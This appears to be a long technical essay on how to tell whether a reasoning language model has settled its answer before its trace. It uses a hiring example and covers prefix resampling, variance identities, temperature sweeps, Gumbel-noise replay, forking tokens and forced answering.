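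The same goes for expressed confidence. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) used a judge model to rate how strongly a model's text supported a conclusion at the beginning and end of its reasoning. The changes were predictable across many models and tasks, usually in the direction the model already favoured. A rational reasoner's beliefs should not change predictably, but the same models' prefix odds would still be a martingale.

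### Where the variance goes

The size of the steps is more informative than their average. Let R be 1 if a run ends in "yes" and 0 if it ends in "no". Before the run, the variance of R is p_0(1 − p_0), which is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for the employer. The prefix odds start at p_0 and end at R, so the steps p_k − p_{k−1} add up to R − p_0.

Squaring that sum gives the square of each step, plus products of earlier steps with later ones. By the time a later step occurs, the earlier one is a known number, and the later one averages zero by the martingale property. The products therefore average zero and drop out, which leaves

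p_0(1 − p_0) = Σ_k E[(p_k − p_{k−1})²]

So the expected squared steps always add up to the variance at the start. For the employer's model that total is 0.21, and the accounts differ over how it is divided among the steps between the first token and the verdict.

*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) uses the identity to test whether people revise their beliefs rationally. In its example, someone tosses two fair coins, one after the other. The chance of two heads starts at 1/4. If the first toss is tails, it falls to 0 and stays there, for a total squared movement of 1/16. If the first toss is heads, it rises to 1/2 and then goes to 0 or 1, for a total of 5/16. The average is 3/16, which equals 1/4 × 3/4.

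Recent work on training reasoning models uses the same identity with "correct" in place of "yes". *BRIAR* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses it to decide where in a trace to take extra samples, and *CreditFilter* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses it to decide which tokens should get the most credit for a right answer. Neither paper applies it to whether a model had decided before it began to reason.

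If the employer's model draws the verdict at the last token, the probability stays at 0.70 until then. It then rises by 0.3 in 70% of runs and falls by 0.7 in the rest, so the expected squared step is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If the model draws the verdict in the first sentence, the expected squared step there is also 0.21, and the probability doesn't move afterward. If the first sentence instead moves the probability to 0.90 or 0.50 with equal chance, the squared step is 0.2² = 0.04. The remaining variance is 0.09 in the first case and 0.25 in the second, or 0.17 on average.

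| How the verdict comes about | First third of the trace | Middle third | Last third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw in the first sentence | 0.21 | 0 | 0 |
| Draw at the last token | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| First sentence moves the odds to 0.90 or 0.50, last token decides | 0.04 | 0 | 0.17 |
| Three considerations, one in each third | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Settled "yes" with a constant risk of derailment | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.08 |

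The three considerations resolve unequal shares of the uncertainty about the verdict. In 54% of traces the first two agree, so the third can't change the verdict. In the other 46% the third decides it, and this accounts for half of the total uncertainty resolved. An answer that forms during reasoning can therefore look as if it was decided late.

The last row uses the earlier example of a 1,000-token trace in which each token has a 1 in 2,800 chance of derailing a settled "yes". The variance is spread almost evenly, but within an individual trace the probability of "yes" rises slowly until the trace derails or ends. It reaches about 0.84 after 500 tokens without a derailment. If the trace derails, the probability drops to 0 at a single token.

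The position of the large steps alone can't identify the settled distribution account, since its draw could come anywhere from the first sentence to the last token. The kind of text they fall on is more informative. If a draw picks the verdict and the reasoning plays no part, the large steps should fall on words that announce a verdict, or on phrasing with no bearing on the applicant. If the answer forms during reasoning, they should fall on sentences that introduce considerations, such as a missing certificate. Derailments could fall on stray tokens of any kind.

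Uncertainty about the next word is a poor guide to where these steps are. A model may be undecided between "Wait" and "Let me check" when both lead to the same verdict. Yang and colleagues point out that models are often very uncertain about wording in redundant checks, after the answer is practically certain. Zhao and colleagues separate the variance contributed by a token into two factors, the probability that two independent draws would differ, multiplied by half the average squared difference in the resulting odds when they do. In Qwen3-8B-Base's correct solutions to maths problems, the most uncertain 10% of tokens accounted for half of the variance, and the other half came from tokens where the model was more certain of the next word.

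### Measuring the steps

The total of 0.21 is an average over traces, so a few traces chosen for their interesting reasoning can be misleading. In the example with 0.90 and 0.50, the total squared movement is only 0.05 for a trace that goes from 0.70 to 0.90 and then to "yes", but 0.85 for one that reaches 0.90 and ends in "no".

Sampling noise is a more serious problem. Each estimate of the prefix odds comes from a limited number of continuations, and because the changes between estimates are squared, errors in either direction add to the measured movement. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues sampled 16 continuations at every sixteenth token. Suppose an experimenter did the same for a 600-token trace in which the true odds stay at 0.70 until the last token. Each estimate would have an error variance of 0.21/16, or about 0.013, and each step would include the errors of two estimates. Over the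 37 steps before the final draw, the squared movement would add up to about 0.97, although the true figure is 0.

Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) encountered this in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, when they measured how five models revised their beliefs as experimental results came in. They tested the measure on a simulated reasoner that was rational by construction. Before they corrected for noise, the reasoner's beliefs appeared to move too much, by 0.024 per step. After the correction, the excess was indistinguishable from zero.

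For prefix odds, a simple remedy is to split the continuations at each prefix into two halves, estimate each step from each half separately, and multiply the two estimates. The errors in the two halves are independent, so they cancel on average. Measuring fewer, more widely spaced prefixes also helps. The expected total remains 0.21 at any spacing, and an experimenter can later measure more closely spaced prefixes where the steps are largest.

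### An early draw or quick reasoning

Suppose measurements show that the first sentence accounts for nearly all of the employer's model's 0.21, and that most "no" runs open with "This applicant looks overqualified". The model may have drawn a verdict at random and then written a justification, starting with a word that fits the verdict. Or it may have drawn one relevant consideration at random and let that decide the case, which would be hasty reasoning. Both processes put the large step in the same sentence, and in both the later text makes no difference to the verdict.

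Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, formalize an early draw as "hypothesis lock-in". The model samples an initial hypothesis with probabilities that depend on the question. It then generates every later token conditional on that hypothesis, so text contradicting it becomes unlikely. In a real model, they suggest, the first few tokens serve as the hypothesis. They tested Llama-3.1-8B on 47 trick questions and found that some confident wrong answers recurred when the model had room for brief reasoning. They describe the evidence as illustrative and accept that models can revise a hypothesis partway through. Their account would also work equally well whether or not the opening hypothesis rested on a reason.

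Changing the later text would not distinguish an early draw from quick reasoning, because the verdict should survive the change in either case. Checking whether the opening depends on the CV would not help either. The state that sets the odds also depends on the CV, so "overqualified" should be a rarer opening on both accounts when the CV shows less experience. Transplanting a whole opening would transfer both a leaning and the reasons for it. Okcu and colleagues found that forced moves followed reasoning text taken from other decisions, but that text also contained both.

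The experimenter has to separate the effect of the reason given in the first sentence from the effect of the inclination it conveys. One test replaces "This applicant looks overqualified" with "My first inclination is to say no" and resamples the rest. If the original sentence raises the share of "no" answers from 30% to 95% and the bare inclination raises it to 90%, the reason contributed little. If the bare inclination raises it only to 40%, the reason accounted for most of the increase. A model that weighs reasons might still give some weight to a first inclination, so a moderate effect from the bare inclination would be hard to interpret.

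A second version keeps the original sentence but edits the CV to make it plainly false, for instance by cutting six years on a help desk to two months. If "overqualified" only marks a verdict already drawn, "no" should remain as likely as before, but if it works as a reason, its effect on the answer should weaken when the trace returns to the CV. Editing the CV also changes p_0, so the experimenter has to run the edited CV without the inserted sentence too.

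The martingale property covers only text that the model samples itself, and the model might never have written an inserted sentence. It is safer to start with openings that occur in the employer's 100 runs, and to compare the prefix odds after "no" openings that give a reason with the odds after "no" openings that do not. Every run begins in the same state, so no hidden difference between the runs can explain a gap between the two groups. But the openings may differ in other ways, such as how firmly they lean towards "no", so the experimenter should match them on firmness before attributing the gap to the reason.

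## Can temperature and random seeds tell the accounts apart?

Temperature and the random seed, the number that starts the sampler's sequence of random draws, are the easiest things to change about the employer's 100 runs because neither requires cutting or rewriting a trace. At a temperature of 0, all 100 runs should end in the same verdict, which might seem to show that temperature caused the variation and that the model had an underlying settled answer.

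However, greedy decoding removes the spread whichever account is true. If a random draw picks the verdict, it now always goes the same way. If the answer forms during reasoning, the model writes the same considerations every time and reaches the same conclusion. The odds also come from the model rather than the temperature setting, since at T = 1 the software samples from exactly the probabilities that the model computes, and other temperatures only rescale them. How quickly the spread shrinks as the temperature falls is more informative than its disappearance at T = 0.

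### Two models of a 70 to 30 split

Suppose that a single token decides the employer's verdict, with a probability of 0.70 for "yes" and 0.30 for "no". Because temperature divides the logits, it also divides the log-odds:

ln(p_T / (1 − p_T)) = (1/T) × ln(p_1 / (1 − p_1))

At T = 1 the log-odds are ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.847. At T = 0.5 they double to 1.695, a probability of about 0.845. The answers vary less, but 15 or 16 runs in 100 still end in "no".

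Now suppose that the model has settled on "yes", but its trace has 30 places where a slip can change the answer to "no", each with a 1.2% chance. The chance of avoiding all 30 slips and answering "yes" is 0.988^30, or about 70%. Halving the temperature from 1 to 0.5 lowers the chance of a slip at each place to 0.012² / (0.012² + 0.988²), or about 0.015%, and raises the chance of "yes" to 99.6%. Each slip becomes about 80 times rarer, whereas the same temperature change only roughly halves the share of "no" when a single 70/30 draw decides the answer.

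Top-p separates these two models even more sharply. With p = 0.95 at T = 1, the expected token at each of the 30 places has a probability of 0.988, which exceeds the threshold on its own, so the software drops the slip and every run ends in "yes". With a balanced draw, the software keeps both options, and the share of runs ending in "yes" stays at 0.70.

The table also includes the earlier example of an answer that forms during reasoning. In that example, a trace contains three considerations, each favourable with probability 0.64, and the majority decides the answer. The table assumes that a single token determines whether a given consideration is favourable.

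| Setting | One balanced draw | Three considerations | Settled "yes" with 30 possible slips |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 0.5 | 0.845 | 0.854 | 0.996 |
| T = 0.7 | 0.770 | 0.777 | 0.947 |
| T = 1 | 0.700 | 0.705 | 0.696 |
| T = 1.5 | 0.638 | 0.640 | 0.213 |
| T = 1, top-p 0.95 | 0.700 | 0.705 | 1.000 |

A hundred runs at T = 0.5 would usually be enough to distinguish slips from a balanced draw. No practical number of runs would distinguish the balanced draw from the three considerations, and adding considerations doesn't help. With 101 of them, each tilted very slightly towards "yes", the share of "yes" answers at T = 0.5 is still about 0.85. A temperature sweep therefore can't in practice distinguish the settled distribution from an answer that forms during reasoning, at least when the considerations are themselves nearly balanced.

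Even a steep rise has more than one explanation. Suppose the applicant lacks a required certificate, and the model has a 1.2% chance of mentioning this at each of 30 points in the trace. Every trace that mentions it ends in "no". The arithmetic is the same as for slips, so lowering the temperature to 0.5 almost eliminates the "no" runs, and setting top-p to 0.95 eliminates them completely. But these runs contain the best reasoning. A sweep can show that the minority answer depends on rare tokens, but not whether those tokens were mistakes or insights.

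### What published sweeps measure

Most published comparisons average over many questions and find that temperature makes little difference. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, compares temperature 0 with the vendors' recommended settings in eleven models and reports no significant change in scores. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) compares temperatures 0 and 1 on 1,094 questions in four open-weight models, including GPT-OSS-120B, and finds that the rate of complete recall differs by less than half a percentage point in each model.

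Averages like these can hide large changes on individual prompts. If a model is right 70% of the time on each of ten questions when sampled, and greedy decoding gets seven right and three wrong, its average stays at 70% even though its behaviour has changed on all ten.

Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, measured individual questions instead. They gave four small open-weight models coding, maths and theory-of-mind questions, and typically drew 1,500 samples per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures. As temperature increased, the chance of a correct answer nearly always either fell from 1, or rose from 0 to a single peak and then fell. Their fitting method forced each curve to have one peak, but they report no sign of more in the data. In a common variant of the second pattern, the peak is very close to temperature zero, so a little randomness is enough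 to move the model off its wrong greedy answer. The two Qwen3 models ran with thinking mode off on the maths and theory-of-mind questions, so the result may not apply to long reasoning traces.

Agreement at a moderate temperature is also easy to overinterpret. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) reports sampling a small DeepSeek reasoning model three times at T = 0.6 on each of 60 ProsQA questions. All three samples agreed on 93% of the questions, which the paper treats as evidence that the model commits to its answer before the trace ends. But the model was right in 97.2% of samples. If each sample independently had that chance of being right, all three would be right 92% of the time. The model's high accuracy therefore explains the agreement, regardless of when the answer was formed.

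### The greedy path can end in a minority answer

Greedy decoding can return the minority verdict, as it did in the earlier example with four openings, so it doesn't necessarily reveal what the model would say if nothing disturbed it. When traces have a second step, it can also miss the most probable trace. Suppose the employer's traces open either with the duties of the job (probability 0.60) or with the applicant's strengths (0.40), and one further step leads to the verdict.

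| Opening | Next step | Verdict | Probability of the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties (0.60) | Missing certificate (0.40) | No | 0.24 |
| Duties (0.60) | Help-desk experience (0.30) | Yes | 0.18 |
| Duties (0.60) | Good references (0.30) | Yes | 0.18 |
| Strengths (0.40) | Good fit for the team (0.85) | Yes | 0.34 |
| Strengths (0.40) | Doubt about salary (0.15) | No | 0.06 |

The answer "yes" has a total probability of 0.70, and the single most probable trace also ends in "yes". But greedy decoding picks the duties first, then the missing certificate, and answers "no". As the temperature falls from 1 to 0.5, 0.25 and 0.1, the share of "yes" falls from 70% to about 66%, 49% and 12%.

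Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, explain why this happens. Low temperature sharpens the choice of each token without accounting for how the probability is split among later tokens, so it favours an opening with many mediocre continuations over one with a single strong continuation. Squaring the probabilities of whole traces and rescaling them would do the opposite in this tree, raising the probability of "yes" to 75%. They say it is a common misconception that the two procedures are the same.

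A defender of the settled answer could say that the model had settled on "no" and that slips produced the 70 "yes" runs. A temperature sweep can test this. If there were 30 places to slip, the chance of slipping at each would have to be about 3.9%, and the share of "no" runs would rise from 30% to 95% at T = 0.5. In the tree, it rises only to about 34%.

In practice, temperature 0 often doesn't give a single answer, because of rounding differences. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic CHAOS*, explain that a server can add numbers in a different order, and so round them differently, depending on which other users' requests it processes in the same batch. If "eggs" has a probability of 0.500 and "butter" 0.499, a tiny shift can reverse their order, and the rest of the text may then diverge. The paper cites work by Atil and colleagues in which accuracy varied by double-digit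 percentages between repeated runs at temperature 0. Fixing the seed doesn't help, because greedy decoding never uses it. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) gives each of its temperature-0 runs a seed but notes that the seeds serve only as labels.

Engineers can remove much of this variation by fixing the order of the additions, though this slows the model somewhat. Any variation that remains acts like a very small amount of sampling and changes the output only when the top tokens are nearly tied. The conflicting verdicts that Blair-Stanek and Van Durme got from commercial models at temperature 0 therefore suggest a near tie somewhere along the greedy path, but it could have been in the verdict itself or in the wording of an early sentence.

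### Sampling the trace and the answer separately

An experimenter who controls the software can use one temperature for the trace and another for the final answer. One design samples the trace at T = 1 and decodes the answer greedily, and the reverse design writes a greedy trace and samples the answer. The accounts make these predictions for the employer's prompt:

| Account | Sampled trace, greedy answer | Greedy trace, sampled answer |
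|---|---|---|
| Settled "yes", strict | All "yes" | All "yes" |
| Settled "yes", noisy | About 70 to 30 | Nearly all "yes" |
| Settled distribution, draw inside the trace | About 70 to 30 | Nearly all the same, "yes" or "no" |
| Settled distribution, draw at the verdict | All "yes" | About 70 to 30 |
| Answer formed during reasoning | About 70 to 30 | Nearly all the same, "yes" or "no" |

Together, the two designs can detect a random draw made at the verdict itself. If sampling the answer after a greedy trace reproduces the full spread of verdicts, and sampling the trace before a greedy answer removes it, then the trace did not determine which verdict was given, which would be strong evidence for the settled distribution account. The opposite result is much less informative, because a random opening phrase, a late derailment or genuine reasoning could each produce it. An all-"no" result from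 the greedy trace would count against a settled "yes", but the tree shows how either of the other accounts could produce it.

The opposite result is also more likely, because most of the randomness enters in the trace. *From Noisy Traces to Stable Gradients* (2025) reports that the trace makes up 55% to 64% of the tokens in a response, and that trace tokens are on average 1.15 to 1.73 times as hard to predict as answer tokens. Those answers were full replies to a user, so the trace's share of the uncertainty would normally be even larger with a one-word verdict.

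Researchers have built parts of these designs for other purposes. *Certainty-Guided Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) saves a 32,000-token trace for each question and seed, cuts it every 1,000 tokens and greedily decodes a short answer at each cut, to decide when a model can stop early. *Beyond the Last Answer* (2025) cuts a greedy trace at intermediate points and continues it either greedily or at T = 1. *Adaptive Decoding via Latent Preference Optimization* (2024) describes a system that learns which parts of a chain of reasoning to sample more freely. To test the accounts, an experimenter would have to run both designs on prompts with a known spread and check that the greedy traces are not unusual in some other way, such as length.

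### Replaying the random draws

Temperature changes the odds at every token at once. A finer method keeps the random numbers from a run and changes something else. It relies on the Gumbel-max trick, a way of sampling that separates the model's probabilities from the noise. For each candidate token i, the software draws a random number g_i from the Gumbel distribution, for instance by taking a uniform random number u between 0 and 1 and computing −ln(−ln u). It then picks the token with the highest total:

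next token = argmax_i (ln p_i + g_i)

This selects each token with exactly the probability p_i. The prompt, the model and the noise together determine the whole text. If a single token decides the employer's verdict, a run ends in "no" when the noise for "no" exceeds the noise for "yes" by more than 0.847, which happens 30% of the time.

Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, used the trick to examine how a text would have continued if one word had been different. They stored the state of the random number generator at every token, edited the text, and regenerated the rest with the same noise. This method tends to keep the original choices. If a model gives A and B probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and samples A, it will still choose A after an edit that raises A's probability to 0.7. In one test, they renamed the heroine of a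 story from Captain Lyra to Captain Maeve. The new version followed the original for several sentences, then drifted away from it and replaced its bitter ending with a happy one.

In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models* (2024), Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues independently used the same method at about the same time, but on texts whose noise nobody had recorded. They inferred noise that would have produced the observed text, then replayed it after steering a model or editing its stored knowledge. Interventions aimed at one trait, such as gender, also changed unrelated completions. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues later compared models under the same noise in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) and needed up to 75% fewer samples. In *Gumbel Machine* (2026), McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues used shared noise to produce improved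 versions of student essays that stay close to the originals.

Replay would let the employer see which individual runs change their verdict. Suppose that one token decides the verdict and that an edit to the CV raises the probability of "yes" from 0.70 to 0.80. To produce a "no", the noise for "no" must now exceed the noise for "yes" by 1.386 instead of 0.847. About 10 of the 100 runs fall between these thresholds and switch from "no" to "yes", and none switches the other way. Corvelo Benz and colleagues prove this one-way property for two models choosing between two single-token answers, and the same reasoning covers one model with two prompts. With fresh noise, about 24 runs would change from "no" to "yes" and 14 from "yes" to "no". Replay therefore makes small effects much easier to detect. If the edit had no overall effect, 10 switches all in one direction would have a probability of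 about 0.002, whereas an unpaired comparison of 70 and 80 "yes" answers gives a p-value of about 0.10.

Switches in one direction only would suggest that few tokens determine the verdict. If switches occur in both directions, either the verdict could depend on many tokens or the noise could be misaligned, so that it no longer lines up with the same tokens. For example, if the edit makes the trace one word longer, the token that determines the verdict gets noise meant for its neighbour. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (Buffalo, Pearson and Klein, 2026) discusses this problem in simulations of populations and recommends tying each random number to a particular event instead of its place in the sequence. A trace has no ready-made list of events, but an experimenter could restart the noise at each sentence or reserve one random number for the verdict.

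The result also depends on the sampling method. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that two samplers can give identical probabilities but different answers about what would have happened in a particular run. *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives a three-state example in which Gumbel noise makes one unobserved outcome more likely and another less likely, although the observation gives no reason to favour either. This matters less for a yes/no verdict than for one with a third option, such as referring the applicant to a colleague.

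No published experiment seems to have used replay to test whether a reasoning model had settled its answer. Chatzi and colleagues come closest, suggesting that replay be used to measure how much each part of an output contributes to the conclusion. An experimenter could change one consideration in the middle of each of the 100 traces, replay the remaining noise, and count the verdicts that switch. Without the change, replaying the noise would only reproduce the original text. Switches in favour of the new consideration should clearly outnumber switches against it if the content of the trace decides the answer, but should be no more common if the content makes no difference.

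### Why a fixed seed is not a decision

With a fixed seed and exactly reproducible arithmetic, everything that determines a run's verdict is in place before the first token. One could therefore say that the answer was already settled, separately for each seed.

Jahrens and Martinetz reply that an answer fixed in this way is not robust. In their game of rock, paper, scissors, changing "Alright, what did you choose?" to "Alright, what is your choice?" may change the option that the model names, even with the same seed. Suppose that under one seed the noise for "no" leads by 0.9, so the employer's run ends in "no". A harmless rewording that barely changes the model's leaning, raising the probability of "yes" from 0.70 to 0.75, moves the threshold from 0.847 to 1.099, and the same seed now gives "yes". The seed also isn't part of the model's state, since the activations at the end of the prompt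 are the same under every seed.

*Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) provides evidence that the seed pushes towards particular tokens regardless of the question. Small language models answered the same benchmark questions many times. In twelve sets of runs where every answer had its own seed, particular questions showed no detectable tendency to be right or wrong together. When all the questions in a pass shared one seed, a strong tendency appeared. In that shared-seed test, on Qwen2.5-7B, the letter of the correct option explained 73% of the variation in how strongly questions followed the main pattern. Noise that favours "B" at a given token position favours it in every question answered at that position, so it does not reflect a decision about any particular question.

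Seeds are still useful for repeating a run, but they don't always work. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) notes that its model provider was not deterministic even with a fixed seed. Each run needs its own seed when estimating the employer's 70 to 30 split, because if a seed does work, using it for 100 runs would produce the same trace 100 times.

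## At what point in a trace are the odds resolved into one answer?

Prefix resampling can show where in a trace the employer's model became likely to say "yes" or "no". Temperature and seed settings can't, because they apply to a whole run. The experimenter generates one complete trace, estimates p_k from a batch of new continuations starting at an early token, then repeats this at later tokens.

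The method takes a lot of compute. With 16 continuations at every sixteenth token of a 1,000-token trace, the model has to generate about 500,000 tokens. A hundred continuations at every token would take about 50 million.

Each account predicts a different curve for a single trace. The table follows a run that ends in "yes", using two earlier examples. In one, a settled "yes" has a 1 in 2,800 chance of derailing at each of 1,000 tokens. In the other, each third of the trace contains one consideration, and in this run the first and last are favourable.

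| Account | Start | After one third | After two thirds | Just before the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settled "yes", noisy | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Settled distribution, draw in the first sentence | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Settled distribution, draw at the verdict | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Answer formed during reasoning | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.64 | 1.00 |

### Forking tokens

Bigelow and colleagues ran their version of the method on GPT-3.5, using 30 questions from each of seven tasks. GPT-3.5 predates reasoning models, but on six of the tasks the prompt told it to work step by step. For each question, they generated one response by greedy decoding. At each token, they took up to ten alternative tokens with a probability of at least 5%, sampled 30 continuations from each, and weighted the answers by that alternative's probability. Analysing one response took about a million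 tokens and cost about $2.

To find sudden changes, they reduced each curve to one number per token, the distance between the current answer distribution and the initial one. A statistical model then divided this series into segments, fitted a straight line to each, and estimated the number of breaks. They counted a response as having a break if the data favoured at least one break over none by a factor of more than 9. No coin-tracking responses had a break, and 7% of short stories did. The share was between 27% and 43% across the maths and question-answering tasks, and 63% for joining the last letters of four names.

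They call a token that causes such a change a forking token. In one example, the model had to identify an actress from her date of birth and a film. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely until the 34th token, where the greedy response named Mia Sara. After that, nearly all continuations gave the wrong answer. Some forking tokens seem irrelevant to the answer. In a maths problem about electricity use, the most likely answer depended on whether the model opened a bracket or wrote "by".

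They also estimated the chance of sampling through the greedy response without drawing any token that would greatly change the answer distribution. The averages ranged from 13% to 33% across the seven tasks. For coin tracking, where no response had a break, the average was only 20%. Many small risks accumulated over the response, much as the noisy form of the settled answer predicts.

The settled distribution account predicts forks at unexpected tokens, though Bigelow and colleagues suggest that such forks might mean that language models don't plan their final answers and instead decide as they sample each token. If the odds of "yes" and "no" are set before the employer's model starts writing, sampling the first word could select the verdict, with "This applicant" leading to "yes" and "The applicant" to "no". Resampling would then find a fork at that word, even though it looks irrelevant.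 Their paper describes a similar case, in which a model is considering two endings for a story and each ending tends to go with a particular wording.

A fork therefore shows that the model had not irrevocably settled on one answer before that token, which the spread of answers already showed. The model could still have had settled odds over the answers.

### Separating forks from noise

Curves based on 20 or 30 continuations per point look jagged. In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) investigated how much of that jaggedness is real. They gave 100 multiple-choice questions to two 8-billion-parameter models, an ordinary Llama model and a DeepSeek reasoning model. They resampled the Llama model at every token and the DeepSeek model at every sentence, 200 times for each likely alternative, using 1.77 billion tokens in total.

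With that many samples, most of the jaggedness disappeared. The curves were flat or drifted slowly, apart from a few sharp forks. The disagreement between independent estimates shrank almost exactly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of samples, as it should if sampling noise caused it. Sharp forks fit a random draw, or one decisive consideration, better than a verdict that builds up from many tiny shifts. They also fit poorly with the idea of a settled answer obscured by noise, because greedy decoding avoids rare slips, so the curve for a greedy response should then climb slowly.

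These findings led to a method that needs fewer samples. It first locates the sharp changes, then averages neighbouring points between them, giving closer points more weight. With measurements at every fourth token, the method made 5 samples per point as accurate as 25, and 30 as accurate as about 100. At 100 samples per point it no longer helped, and at the largest forks it was slightly less accurate than the raw data. The method also needs closely spaced measurements. With 30 samples per point, the error near forks rose from 0.07 at every fourth token to 0.16 at every sixteenth, where the method effectively missed the fork.

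*Beyond the Last Answer* goes to the other extreme and generates only one continuation from each of many points in a trace. On competition maths problems, the seven models' answers tended to converge quickly when they solved the problem and to fluctuate when they failed. But single continuations can't separate changing odds from constant ones. Even if the odds of "yes" stay at 0.70 throughout, two successive continuations will disagree 42% of the time. The paper's illustrations also come from greedy continuations of a greedy trace, which should reproduce the original, so something else must have caused the fluctuations they show, perhaps the reformatted prompt.

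### Trajectories in sixteen models

Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues tested the widest set of models, sixteen with open weights, on four benchmarks covering school arithmetic, algebra and multiple-choice science. For each question they sampled one trace of up to 600 tokens at a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.9. At every sixteenth token, they estimated the answer distribution from 16 continuations.

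Several measures summarise each trajectory. One is the number of times the leading answer changes. Another is the effective number of answers, defined as the exponential of the distribution's entropy. For the employer's 70 to 30 split, it is 1.84. A trace's commitment point is the first point from which one answer keeps a probability of at least 0.8 until the end.

On every measure, traces from the same model on the same task differed more than models or tasks did on average. The time of commitment, as a fraction of the trace, had a standard deviation of 0.32 within a model and task, 0.16 between models, and 0.07 between tasks. So even one model commits at widely different points on different questions.

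Instruction-tuned models had fewer answers in contention than their base versions, changed their leading answer less often, and committed to an answer earlier. They were also more accurate. Larger models showed the same tendency, but more weakly. Raising the temperature left more answers in contention and delayed commitment, but had less effect on how often the leading answer changed.

With 16 continuations, the standard error of an estimated probability can be as high as 0.125. At a probability of 0.70 it is 0.115, so a step between two measured points would have to be about 0.32 to stand out from chance, and more if the experimenter searches a whole trace for the largest step. This sampling error also badly inflates the counts of leader changes. The leading answer will appear to change at about 14% of steps if the true probability stays at 0.70, and at about 64% if it stays at 0.50. These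 figures count ties as changes, as the study's definition does.

A model with a broader answer distribution will therefore look more changeable even if its odds never move. This could explain part of the effect of instruction tuning. Commitment times have a similar problem, because a true probability of 0.85 will produce an estimate below 0.8 about a fifth of the time, and each dip makes the trace appear to commit later.

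Limits on the length of continuations can also create false jumps. In *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, Bulut (2026) resampled the traces of two small models on 89 maths problems, with a limit of 1,024 reasoning tokens per continuation. In one model, some traces seemed to contain a breakthrough in the middle, after which most continuations succeeded. But when Bulut raised the limit to 4,096 tokens, the model solved the same problems from the first 16 tokens of the trace, so the apparent breakthrough was the point where the remaining work began to fit within the original limit.

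Bulut then compared partial traces with fresh attempts that had the same total number of tokens. The partial trace met the study's test for an advantage that more tokens alone could not explain in only 1 of the 178 combinations of problem and model. Still, continuing a long prefix beat starting again in all nine exactly matched comparisons. Bulut also ran extra continuations in 148 cases where the first four had given mixed results. In 55 of these cases, three to five of the eight continuations succeeded, which suggests that many partial traces leave the outcome open.

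### When a forced answer stops changing

Several studies use a measurement that takes less compute, called forced answering. The experimenter stops the reasoning partway through the trace and asks for an answer immediately. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) describes a version for four-option multiple-choice questions that reads each option's probability directly, so it needs no long continuations.

Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, forced an answer after every sentence in traces from several open-weight models. For Qwen3-4B, the forced answer changed at some point in only 32% of queries, and the model wrote an average of 760 more tokens after the last change. The results differ greatly between tasks. The table gives the share of traces in which the forced answer never changed, from before the first sentence to the end.

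| Task | Qwen3-4B | GPT-OSS-20B, high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a software tool | 99% | 96% |
| Multiple-choice questions | 67% | 64% |
| Writing a search query | 63% | 97% |
| Maths with a numeric answer | 24% | 15% |

The figures in the table exclude changes that lasted only a few sentences. Qwen3-4B's forced answer changed 0.6 times per multiple-choice trace with this smoothing and 3.6 times without it. Datta and colleagues regard the brief changes as local instability, which is plausible but hard to verify from the forced answers alone.

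In the tool-choice study, reasoning almost never moved the model away from the tool it would have picked immediately, which looks like a settled answer. But the study followed one trace per query, so it didn't measure how much the choice varies between runs. If the model picks the same tool in every run, there is no disagreement to explain, and the result is weak evidence about prompts like the employer's.

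In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) also forced an answer after every sentence, using three models and four sets of maths, logic and science questions. They define the commitment boundary as the sentence after which the model's confidence in its forced answer rises most. Any rising curve has a largest step, so the size of that rise is more informative than its existence. In gpt-oss-20b's maths traces, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The boundary's position depended mainly on the model. Gemma 4 26B often reached it after 13% to 23% of the trace, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%.

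They kept only traces in which reasoning helped, and dropped those where the model could already answer correctly without it. This suits a study of how reasoning produces answers, but it removes many of the cases in which an answer might have been in place from the start, so their results can't show how common such cases are.

To test the boundary, the researchers altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces on competition problems. When they altered 20% of the numbers before the boundary and cut the trace there, the answer stayed the same in 61% of runs. When they kept the whole trace and altered 20% of the numbers after the boundary, it stayed the same in 95%. The comparison is uneven because in the second case the model could still read the intact earlier text. When they altered half of the later numbers, 28% of the answers changed, which is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that the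 later text has little to no impact.

The same model showed no such sharp boundary in the grid world of Okcu and colleagues. Its forced move changed an average of six times and typically stabilised about halfway through the trace. The chance that it would change at the next measured point fell from 13% in the first tenth of the trace to 2% in the last. Sharp boundaries may therefore be partly due to using problems where one calculation gives the answer.

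### Forcing an answer and letting the model finish

A forced answer that no longer changes can still differ from the answer the model would reach if it continued. *VERS* (2026) compares the two on 387 questions. A model reasoned until four forced answers in a row agreed, which typically took about 540 tokens. Returning that answer gave an accuracy of 39.5%, whereas letting the model continue from the same text gave about 53%. Continuing must therefore have changed the answer on at least one question in eight.

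A third option was to end the reasoning but let the model write out its answer normally, which gave 49.4%. Much of the gap therefore arose because the model cannot do any working when it is forced to answer.

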